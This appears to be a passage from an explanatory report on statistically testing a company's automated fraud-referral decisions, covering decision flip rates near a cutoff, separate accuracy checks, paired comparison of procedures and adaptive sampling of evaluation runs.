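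Most of the test cases should lie near the cutoff, since cases far from it rarely flip. Suppose the company reruns 300 matters whose first average was between 0.70 and 0.90, and 24 get a different decision. The flip rate is then 8%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 12%. Such matters make up about 5% of the caseload, so roughly 0.4% of all decisions would flip.

The company should test accuracy in a separate exercise, using cases with known outcomes that it did not use to set its cutoffs. It should count wrong referrals and missed frauds separately, because most suppliers are honest and overall accuracy could be high even if many frauds were missed.

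One way to test whether the new procedure is better than a single estimate is to run both on the same labelled matters and compare them only where they disagree. If the new procedure is right on 26 of 40 such matters and wrong on 14, the result is encouraging, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

Adaptive sampling can also reduce the number of runs this testing needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a test once the estimate of a model's score is precise enough. In nine trials, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It removed more runs when scores were continuous than when answers were marked only right or wrong. The tool samples more cautiously when a model almost never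 succeeds, to avoid missing rare successes. A company looking for rare flips needs the same caution, because a few dozen reruns without a flip are weak evidence. It takes about 300 reruns without a flip to show with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 1%.
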